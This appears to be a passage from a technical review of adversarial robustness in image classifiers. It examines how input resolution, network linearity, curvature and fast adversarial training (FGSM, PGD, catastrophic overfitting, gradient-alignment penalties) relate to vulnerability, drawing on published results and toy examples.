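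For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB between 64 and 400 pixels. Taking square roots turns the figures into typical changes per pixel:

| Dataset | 64 pixels a side | 400 pixels a side | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 3.9 times |
| Food-30 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.4 times |
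| ResynthDB | 2.2/255 | 0.45/255 | 4.8 times |

A constant ratio would mean no reduction, while the square-root law predicts a reduction by a factor of 400/64 = 6.25. These networks fall between the two. Results for normally trained networks varied more. For ResNet-50, the reduction was at most a factor of 1.6 on VegSeed but 11.5 on ResynthDB. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but no single power of d describes its size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when the classes differ only in weak cues, as with images from different generators.

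The CLIP results are hard to explain by the size of the network's input, because CLIP's encoder always receives a 224 × 224 image. Every photograph is enlarged or shrunk to that size first, and the encoder's weights stayed fixed throughout. The normally trained CLIP classifiers still became easier to fool at higher resolution on all three datasets. The cause must therefore be something else, perhaps the extra detail in the photographs or the resizing. For example, enlarging a 64-pixel image smooths any perturbation an attacker has added to it, so the attacker cannot produce most of the perturbations that the encoder could receive.

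Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the architecture of the networks, the distribution of images or high-dimensional geometry, in which almost every point can lie close to a boundary. They did find that classes of real images are much less spread out than the geometric theorems usually assume, so the theorems give no useful prediction here. They drew a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which those images varied. As VegSeed images grew from 32 to 96 pixels a side, the average side of the box shrank from about 0.45 to 0.05 of the pixel range.

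Haldar and colleagues found the same trend with ResNet-18 networks that distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Vulnerability to max-norm PGD rose with resolution. The number of inputs grew 25-fold from the smallest size to the largest, but one estimate of the dimension of the set of images stayed at 12 and another rose only from 29 to 31. These estimates are rough, and the larger photographs may still contain additional useful detail.

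Extra detail can help a network resist attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a "Mini-ImageNet" of about 80,000 images at 256 × 256 pixels, merged into 12 classes, then shrank the images to test lower resolutions. Vulnerability again increased with resolution. But networks trained with PGD achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking images is not the best defence.

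In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, adversarially trained networks also became easier to fool at higher resolution. One possible reason is that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as it succeeded. Networks that were easier to fool therefore trained on smaller perturbations, which may have made the training less protective at high resolution.

### Attacks on part of an image

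Another way to study dimension is to keep the network fixed and limit how many dimensions the attacker can perturb. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* did this with PGD on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some runs, the attacker could change only a random subset of each image's pixel values, and in others the perturbation had to lie in a random subspace. On ImageNet, the success rate fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

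Success depended almost entirely on ε × s for max-norm attacks and ε × √s for Euclidean ones, where ε is the attacker's budget and s is the share of dimensions the attacker controls. The paper derives both rules from a linear classifier. A random tenth of the weights has, on average, a tenth of the sum of absolute values and about √0.1 = 0.32 of the Euclidean length. An attacker who controls a tenth of the pixels therefore needs 10 times the max-norm budget or 3.2 times the Euclidean budget for the same success rate.

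The close match supports the idea that trained networks are nearly linear over the distance of an attack, although earlier work that allowed for curved boundaries predicts the same Euclidean rule. It doesn't resolve Tanay and Griffin's objection, because the study measures the value of extra dimensions to an attacker when the margin is fixed, and the dispute is over how resolution affects the margin. The paper suggests that limiting an attacker to some number of dimensions is effectively equivalent to using data with that many dimensions. But preventing the attacker from changing some pixels leaves the network's ordinary output unchanged, whereas shrinking the image can reduce that output along with the attacker's gain.

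### An experiment to separate the explanations

Shrinking a photograph removes both inputs and detail. To separate their effects, researchers could train matched networks on three versions of the same photographs: the originals at 256 pixels a side, copies shrunk to 64 pixels, and the shrunken copies enlarged back to 256 by repeating pixels. The enlarged copies have as many inputs as the originals but no more detail than the shrunken ones. Fooling a network trained on the enlarged copies should take about the same change per pixel as fooling one trained on the originals if the number of inputs matters most, or one trained on the shrunken copies if detail matters most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged images from one dataset and shrank images from another, so their results don't allow this comparison.

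Attacks on the enlarged copies could also use only perturbations that average to zero within each 4 × 4 block. A network that averages each block first would not respond to them, so if the attacks succeed, the cause must be the network's sensitivity to differences between pixels that were identical before the attack. Varying the starting weights and weight decay would help show whether that sensitivity was learned or left over from the starting weights.

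The role of high-dimensional geometry is harder to test, because the geometric arguments cover every possible classifier and an experiment covers only a few. For enlarged copies, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues already rules out geometry as the reason for any extra vulnerability per pixel. For original photographs, a single network could show that higher resolution doesn't have to make a classifier easier to fool. Fooling that network at 400 pixels a side would have to take at least as large a change per pixel as fooling the best possible network at 64.

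## How linear trained networks are along adversarial directions

The success rates of attacks on part of an image are only indirect evidence that trained networks respond almost linearly. Other researchers have studied the response directly by mapping decision regions, measuring curvature and the error of first-order predictions, and counting linear regions. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

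An exact formula shows what the linearity hypothesis needs. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) writes the change in the loss as an integral along the straight path from x to x + δ:

loss(x + δ) − loss(x) = average of g(x + tδ) · δ, for t from 0 to 1

where g(x + tδ) is the gradient after the attack has covered a share t of the distance. Call g · δ the slope along the attack. The first-order prediction uses the slope at the start, so it is accurate whenever the average slope along the path is close to the initial one. It doesn't matter how often the slope changes, or what the gradient does in other directions.

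The prediction also gets worse with distance, so a measurement of linearity means little without its ε. If a smooth network's gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the error is at most K/2 times the squared length of δ, so doubling the perturbation can quadruple the error. This bound does not apply to ReLU networks.

### Slices of the decision regions

In a 2016 book chapter, Warde-Farley and Goodfellow mapped how a convolutional network classifies points around randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Each map is a two-dimensional slice through image space, with the FGSM direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other, both from −ε to ε. Pal and Vidal (2020) reproduce the maps in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* but don't give the value of ε. The boundaries between classes look roughly straight, which Pal and Vidal cite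 as evidence for local linearity.

A straight boundary is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because a nonlinear function can also have one. Suppose the correct class leads by m³ points, where m is a linear function of the image. The boundary is the flat surface m = 0. At m = 2, the lead is 8 and falls at a rate of 12 per unit of m, so the first-order approximation puts the boundary 0.67 units away instead of 2. Each map also shows only two of 3,072 dimensions, so a boundary that is straight in one random direction can still curve in others.

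Pal and Vidal tested the approximation more directly, on a four-layer ReLU network that separates MNIST 0s from 1s. They attacked it at a fixed Euclidean budget, then compared the network's answers with those of its first-order approximation at each original image:

| Attack | Images the network misclassified | Images the approximation misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 37.0% | 51.7% |
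| PGD, ten steps | 52.3% | 14.4% |

PGD was more effective than the single step, which would be impossible with two classes and an exactly linear score. On at least 38% of the images, PGD fooled the network with a perturbation that should have failed under the linear approximation from the initial gradient. The single step was also less effective than the approximation predicted, but it still fooled the network on more than a third of the images, so the initial gradient was useful even where the approximation was inaccurate.

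Pal and Vidal defend the assumption of locally flat boundaries by noting that the bends where flat pieces of a ReLU network's boundary meet have zero volume. But an attack can move an image by a distance of up to ε, and the set of images within ε of a bend has nonzero volume. How many images it contains depends on ε and on how densely the bends are packed.

### The gap between true and predicted loss

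Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure nonlinearity as the largest error in the first-order prediction anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = maximum over permitted δ of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − g · δ|

A perturbation δ changes the loss by at most |g · δ| + γ. The first term is the size of the first-order change predicted by the gradient g, and γ is the largest error in that prediction over all allowed perturbations. The perturbation that produces this error may not be the one an attacker would choose.

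They measured γ on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255, for copies of a wide 28-layer residual network adversarially trained with different numbers of PGD steps. They used 50 optimisation steps to search for the largest error.

| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
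| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so an error of 0.1 means the predicted probability is off by about 10%, and an error of 10 means it is off by a factor of about 22,000. Training against attacks of one or two steps produced a jagged loss that the gradient predicted poorly, a form of gradient masking. With four or more steps, the gradient predicted the loss well over the whole perturbation budget.

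These figures don't show how linear an ordinary network is, because Qin and colleagues trained every network in the comparison on adversarial examples. Also, γ is calculated from the loss, so even a perfectly linear classifier can have a large γ. Suppose an attack reduces a two-class linear model's margin from 5, which is a correct answer, to −5, which is a wrong one. The loss starts at 0.007 and its slope there is also tiny, so the predicted rise is 0.07, but the actual rise is 5. The whole gap of 4.93 comes from the loss function, which is nearly flat for confident correct answers and steep for wrong ones.

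The same effect may explain part of the gap that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between the predicted and actual rise in loss on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The linearity hypothesis concerns how the network responds to its input, so the class scores are a fairer test than the loss.

γ can also be small because the loss changes little, even if it is not close to linear. If every change in the loss shrinks tenfold, γ shrinks tenfold too, although the loss curves just as much relative to its slope. Dividing the error by the actual change in the loss would remove this dependence on scale.

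### Curvature of the loss and the boundary

Curvature is how fast the gradient changes from point to point. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) estimated it for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They moved each image a short distance in some direction and divided the change in the loss gradient by that distance. The distance can't be zero, because a measurement at a single point would miss every bend in a ReLU network. The paper doesn't give the distance used for these estimates, so they are hard to compare with any particular ε.

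Averaged over 100 test images, curvature was large in only a few of the 3,072 principal directions. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. An attacker's step along the gradient therefore runs partly along the most curved directions, which a slice along a random direction would probably miss.

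Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the CIFAR-10 network for 20 more passes on adversarial examples. The curvature of its loss fell sharply. Its decision boundary, which they plotted in slices along the direction perpendicular to the boundary and a random direction, moved further from the image and became flatter. The attacks also changed in relative strength. At a max-norm budget of 4/255, accuracy was as follows:

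| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Extra steps lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by nearly 38 percentage points but the fine-tuned network's by only 4. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the robust network is harder to fool, yet the simplest attack on it works almost as well as an elaborate one. The difference probably doesn't come from the advantage PGD can have on linear scores with several classes, since both networks have ten classes.

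The ordinary network was still fairly predictable at 4/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same paper had 94.9% accuracy on clean images. If the two networks are the same, one step reduced accuracy by about three-fifths as much as 20 steps did.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that their results contradict the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They reason that an attacker needs a shorter step if the loss curves upwards. For example, suppose the loss starts with a slope of 1 and must rise by 1 to change the label. The attacker has to move a distance of 1 if the slope stays constant, but only 0.5 if the slope increases by 4 per unit of distance.

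This shows that curvature can make a network easier to fool when the initial slope is fixed. The slope matters too, since in the same analysis a larger gradient also shortens the step needed to fool it. Part of the upward curve may again come from the loss formula. But the boundary depends only on the class scores, so its flattening shows that fine-tuning did change the shape of the network's own response.

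### Counting the linear regions an attack crosses

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) makes the most forceful case that trained networks are too nonlinear for the 2014 explanation. Its method, ExactLine, finds every point on a straight line through input space where a piecewise linear network bends, without sampling. In the first layer, the input to each ReLU changes linearly along the line. If that input is q at the start and r at the end, with opposite signs, the unit switches on or off at a fraction q/(q − r) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the line at all such points, then repeats this for the next layer within each piece.

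In the earlier two-unit example, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂), moving in a straight line from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.9, 1.0) raises the first unit's input from 0.3 to 0.9, so that unit stays on. The second unit's input falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so it switches off 0.5/0.6 = 83% of the way along. The line therefore crosses two linear regions, and the slope of f along it changes once.

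Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They drew a line from each test image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified, and a second line of the same length in a random direction. They don't report ε for these lines. The lines crossed many linear regions, whereas each would have stayed inside one if the network were exactly linear around the image. In one set of ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random line, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed fewer regions than their random counterparts. The extra bends in the FGSM direction fit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that gradients point partly towards directions of high curvature.

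Robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer regions for the same change in input. Networks trained with PGD had fewer regions, and those trained with DiffAI, which trains on computed bounds for a whole neighbourhood of each image, had fewer still. Robust networks are therefore more linear by region counts and boundary slices, which depend on the scores, as well as by measurements of the loss. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer regions, or something else causes both.

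Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the core assumption of the linearity hypothesis, which they take to be that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. But Goodfellow and colleagues also applied the hypothesis to sigmoid networks, whose smooth units don't divide the input space into linear regions, so they can't have meant that the two images must share one. Sotoudeh and Thakur themselves acknowledge that a reasonably constant gradient would be enough for the hypothesis.

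They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every region along the FGSM line, weighting each region by its length, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This difference is a much more serious objection to the linearity hypothesis than the number of regions. In wide random two-layer networks, by contrast, a short step barely changes the gradient.

### Many bends and changing gradients

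Neither number determines how accurate the first-order prediction is. The region count doesn't because a network can be nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions and far from linear along a path that crosses only two. If an attack of length 1 crosses 1,000 equal regions in which the slope alternates between 9 and 11, starting at 9, the initial slope predicts a rise of 9 and the actual rise is 10. If another attack of length 1 crosses two regions, with a slope of 10 in the first half and −10 in the second, the prediction is 10 and the actual rise is zero.

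Sotoudeh and Thakur's data contain an example of bends averaging out. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's answer, requires the average gradient along a straight line from a black image to the image in question. In three CIFAR-10 networks, these lines crossed an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear regions. Yet with their best sampling method, 92 to 223 evenly spaced gradients were enough, on average, to estimate the result to within 5%, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. Most of the bends were evidently small or cancelled out. But a linear function would have needed only one gradient, so the networks were far from linear along these lines, which were also much longer than a typical adversarial perturbation.

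A gradient can also change a great deal without affecting the slope along the attack. Consider a score with two ReLUs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 · max(0, x₁ − 0.05) − 2.5 · max(0, x₂ − 0.05)

At (0, 0) both units are off and the gradient is (1, 1). An attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.1 who wants to raise the score moves to (0.1, 0.1). Halfway there, both units switch on and the gradient jumps to (3.5, −1.5). The change, (2.5, −2.5), is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient. But the coordinates of the new gradient also add up to 2, so the score keeps rising at the same rate and ends at 0.2, exactly the value predicted from the initial gradient.

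The change in gradient does matter to an attacker who can change direction partway. At (0.1, 0.1), reducing x₂ raises the score, and the best permitted point is (0.1, 0.05), where the score is 0.275. So a network can be exactly linear along the FGSM path and still give PGD a substantial advantage over FGSM. In this example, linearity fully explains why FGSM works but only about 73% of what the best attack can achieve.

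This example shows that a 250% change is compatible with a constant slope, but it doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. A 250% difference does mean that the later gradients are large, since a gradient that changes by 2.5 times its original length must end up at least 1.5 times as long. Some of that growth could again come from the loss formula, because Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is normally the gradient of the loss. In the linear model with a margin of 5, the loss gradient becomes about 148 times as long during the attack, although the score is exactly linear. An average of percentages can also depend heavily on a few images with tiny starting gradients.

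Their result therefore rules out an exactly linear response and makes a nearly constant gradient unlikely, at least for the networks they tested. It does not show whether the scores are nearly linear along the attack. Testing that would require comparing the predicted and actual fall in the correct class's lead at several values of ε. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a similar measure. It calculates the mean squared difference between the correct class's pre-softmax score and a linear prediction along the FGSM direction, over steps up to twice a reference size. Squared differences grow with the scale of the scores, so networks with larger scores can look less linear than they are.

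### FGSM success as a measure of linearity

Liu and colleagues use the fall in accuracy under FGSM as a proxy for linearity, which makes the hypothesis circular. If a network counts as linear because FGSM fools it, then the claim that FGSM fools networks because they are linear is true by definition.

The proxy also gives inconsistent rankings. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after altering different shares of the training images, and attacked them at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255:

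| Altered images | Clean accuracy | Fall at 1/255 (percentage points) | Fall at 8/255 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.33% | 30.4 | 84.4 |
| 90% | 74.81% | 55.2 | 72.2 |

The network trained on more altered images appears more linear at 1/255 but less linear at 8/255. The order reverses because accuracy can't fall below zero, so a network that starts with lower accuracy can lose less of it.

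Judged by the drop in accuracy under FGSM, adversarial training appears to make networks less linear, but curvature, boundary slices and region counts indicate that it makes them more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' robust, fine-tuned network kept 61.0% accuracy under FGSM, so it lost at most 39 percentage points, while the ordinary network lost about 57.

### Transformers and multimodal models

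Few measurements exist for newer architectures, and none fully tests an ordinary image classifier along an adversarial direction. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) compares approximation errors for four adversarially trained networks, using 500 CIFAR-10 images and a max-norm budget of 8/255. Relative to the size of the network's output, the error was 0.00088 for ResNet18, 0.00077 for DenseNet121, 0.00064 for VGG16 and 0.000044 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, about a twentieth of ResNet18's. ResNet18's error was 0.0033 on both Tiny ImageNet (at 4/255) and MNIST (at 76/255).

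These errors are very small, but they may not measure linearity. The paper labels the error R₃, which suggests that it is what remains after a quadratic approximation, not a linear one. If so, a network could curve considerably and still have a small error, as long as it curved smoothly. All the networks were also adversarially trained, which probably made them more linear than ordinary ones. Ordinary transformers may be much less linear, since the Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues studied had a lot of curvature for their gradient penalty to remove.

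*Semantic Router* (2025) measures how far the image features of multimodal models, which take both images and text, deviate from a linear (first-order) prediction. It starts from an adversarial perturbation and adds a unit-length image vector multiplied by α. For the model it calls Intern, the relative error was at most 0.03 for α up to 1, and 0.16 at α = 2. For Qwen, the error reached 0.85 at α = 50.

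Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, so most attacks are longer than the range over which Intern's features were almost exactly linear. The comparison is approximate because the step follows an ordinary image instead of an adversarial direction, and the measurement is of features rather than class scores.

Even at α = 50, the predicted features for Qwen had a similarity of 0.64 to the true ones. The features from the linear prediction were badly inaccurate, but their direction was roughly correct, which can be enough for a one-step attack to succeed.

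## Whether making networks more linear protects them

Most of the evidence suggests that training networks to be more linear makes them harder to fool. This is the opposite of what we would expect if networks were easy to fool because they are too linear. The evidence comes mostly from adversarial training and from penalties that keep a network's gradient steady.

### Training on one-step examples

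Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST by averaging two losses, one for each original image and one for its FGSM version at ε = 0.25. This cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Their first network's error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had a clean error of 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with adversarial training.

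In the 2014 paper, FGSM examples made for an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made from that network's own gradients. An attacker who knows a network's weights should do better than one who doesn't, so in hindsight the result looks like a warning that the adversarially trained network's gradients were a poor guide to where it fails.

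In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the same training on a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM-perturbed images. They called this higher accuracy on perturbed images label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label, which the network learns to use.

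Mądry and colleagues then tested such networks with PGD. These are the accuracies of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network is almost immune to FGSM but no better than the first against PGD. FGSM examples made for an ordinary network of the same design reduced the second network's accuracy to 53.7%, so even one-step perturbations could fool it if they came from another network's gradients. Mądry and colleagues add that FGSM training is more reasonable at small budgets, where the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

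### How the loss bends

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training on one-step examples rewards a low loss at the point the one-step attack reaches. A network can achieve this by having a low loss everywhere within the budget, which is real robustness. It can also curve the loss near each image so that the gradient there no longer points towards the damaging perturbations, which is a form of gradient masking.

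A one-pixel example shows how a small bend can do this. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points, and an attacker can change the pixel's brightness by up to 1 in either direction. If the lead rises by 3 points per unit of brightness, FGSM darkens the pixel by 1, which lowers the lead to −1 and changes the label. Suppose instead that within 0.1 of the original value, the lead falls by 1 point per unit of brightness, while the slope elsewhere stays the same. FGSM then brightens the pixel by 1 and raises the lead to 4.6, making the network more confident than it was on the clean image. Darkening the pixel by 1 would still lower the lead to −0.6, so the bend defeats the one-step attack but leaves the network almost as vulnerable as before.

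In this example, an attacker can escape the bend by first moving the pixel by 0.5 in a random direction and then taking a gradient step of 0.5, which works half the time. Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea against an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples for ImageNet. At a budget of 16/256, an ordinary one-step attack raised the error rate only from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%. With a random step first, the error rate was 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so a random direction was a better start than the network's own gradient.

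They also measured the bending more directly. On an ordinarily trained Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, and on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. (Neither figure for the ordinary network suggests much linearity at this budget.)

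The adversarially trained network was steeper near the images than the ordinary network, with an average gradient norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10. To first order, one-step training penalizes the gradient, so it should have made the gradient smaller. But at a budget where that approximation was poor, the gradient grew and the loss became more curved.

To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues added training examples perturbed to fool other networks, whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken these attacks by curving its own loss surface. With an Inception ResNet v2, this method reduced the worst error rate from 34.5% to 27.0% under attacks transferred from other models. It did not protect the networks against iterative attacks that used their own gradients.

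### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training returned to favour when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a small change could make it work. They started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image, and clipped the result back to the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they measured accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts:

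| Training attack | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The version with a step of 10/255 took 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 minutes for PGD training. Its robustness was probably not another case of gradient masking. On small MNIST networks, where exact verification is possible, Wong and colleagues proved that 96.8% of test images were safe at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training with a random start, and 96.7% after PGD training.

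The zeros in the table come from a sudden collapse during training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, a fairly robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this happens on the training images too. Stopping just before the collapse preserves some robustness but leaves accuracy on clean images lower. FGSM from the original image then gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD and 71.14% on clean images.

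Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked gradient alignment through one such collapse. Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is exactly linear there and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. A ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at 8/255 collapsed at about the 23rd pass. Within one pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM. One-step training therefore worked for as long as the network stayed nearly linear over the budget.

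The network's gradient alignment was also high before training, at 0.85, in line with the theorems on random networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that gradient alignment is at least 0.5 in very wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same collapse in a convolutional network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Noise within the budget was enough to switch on many of its ReLUs, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

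### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it varies the training examples. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, so a network might become robust only to such perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every perturbation to change each pixel by the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety does not explain why a random start helps.

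Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. At the recommended step size, the perturbation has about the same Euclidean length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with plain FGSM at 7/255 and early stopping gave 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that a random start helps a network recover once a collapse has begun. In its experiment, plain FGSM training also produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns how a collapse begins.

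In either case, a random start is only a partial solution. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255. In their ImageNet experiment at 6/255, which they ran only once, the random start did worse than plain FGSM, with 0.1% robust accuracy compared with 20.6%.

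Later methods use larger random perturbations without clipping them, or start from perturbations saved from earlier passes. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these methods and concludes that they still don't adequately explain why the collapse happens. Newer architectures can also collapse, as did the Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2024.

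### Three penalties for nonlinearity

Other researchers have tried to make networks more linear by adding a penalty to the training loss. The three main penalties differ in whether they also discourage a large loss gradient g(x) at an image x.

The alignment penalty of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, called GradAlign, is

λ × average of [1 − cosine of the angle between g(x) and g(x + η)]

where η is a random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the penalty's strength. It depends only on the gradient's direction. If the gradient is (1, 1) at the image and (10, 10) nearby, the penalty is zero.

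The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues depends on size as well. In the form that Andriushchenko and Flammarion give, it is

λ × (length of g(x + δ) − g(x))²

where δ is the FGSM perturbation. A change from (1, 1) to (10, 10) gives 162λ. But halving every gradient cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a network can reduce it by becoming less steep as well as by becoming straighter.

Qin and colleagues penalise the two things separately:

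λ × γ(ε, x) + μ × |δ · g(x)|

Here γ is the largest error in the first-order prediction of the loss, as before, and δ is the perturbation that produces it. The first term discourages departures from linearity, and the second, weighted by μ, discourages a large first-order change in the loss. Finding δ takes several gradient steps, but fewer than PGD training normally needs.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion collected results for all three on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

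| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.03% | 0.00% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.20% | 36.30% |
| Local linearity penalty, two steps | 90.46% | 44.50% |
| FGSM with alignment penalty | 81.00% | 47.58% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.88% | 50.04% |

The comparison is rough because the attacks differ and the network with the local linearity penalty was larger than the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their penalty as on par with adversarial training. These figures don't support that claim at this budget, but the rise from zero to 36.30% came without any training on adversarial examples.

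The alignment penalty prevented catastrophic overfitting at every perturbation size tested on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255. At 16/255, FGSM training without the penalty ended with zero accuracy under attack, with or without a random start. With the penalty, accuracy was 28.88%, against 33.24% for ten-step PGD training. AutoAttack lowered the penalised network's accuracy to 20.56%, so the weaker attack had overstated its robustness, though most of that robustness was real. Training with the penalty takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

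The most informative result, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention only briefly, is that the alignment penalty did not significantly improve robustness when they used it without FGSM examples. Steady gradients helped by making the one-step attack accurate, and training against that accurate attack protected the network.

### Slope and curvature

"Too linear" runs together two quantities, slope and curvature. A straight line has no curvature but can have any slope.

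Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points, and after an attacker has moved the input a distance t the lead is

2 − s × t − ½ × c × t²

where s is the initial slope and c is the curvature. With a budget of 1, four combinations give different outcomes:

| Slope s | Curvature c | Lead at t = 1 | Distance at which the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.78 |
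| 3 | −4 | 1 | never |

The first two cases are equally linear, but an attack succeeds only on the steeper one. In the third case, the initial slope is gentle, but the curve steepens along the way and the attack succeeds. Straightening this curve without changing its initial slope would turn it into the second case, where the attack fails. In the fourth case, the initial slope is steep, but the curve levels off before the lead is gone, so the attack fails. Straightening this curve in the same way would make the attack succeed. So whether more linearity helps depends on the slope and on which way the curve bends.

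Training results suggest that robustness depends on the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. PGD training lowers the highest loss it can find within the perturbation budget. A steep slope and an upward bend in the loss both raise that maximum, so PGD training favors reducing both. This would explain why adversarially trained networks are more linear by most measures and also more robust. The alignment penalty constrains only the gradient's direction, so a steep straight line satisfies it perfectly. The 2014 logistic regression model does too, yet FGSM fooled it almost every time. By contrast, the gradient penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used on ImageNet acts on slope, and it came close to PGD training in robustness, although it also reduced curvature.

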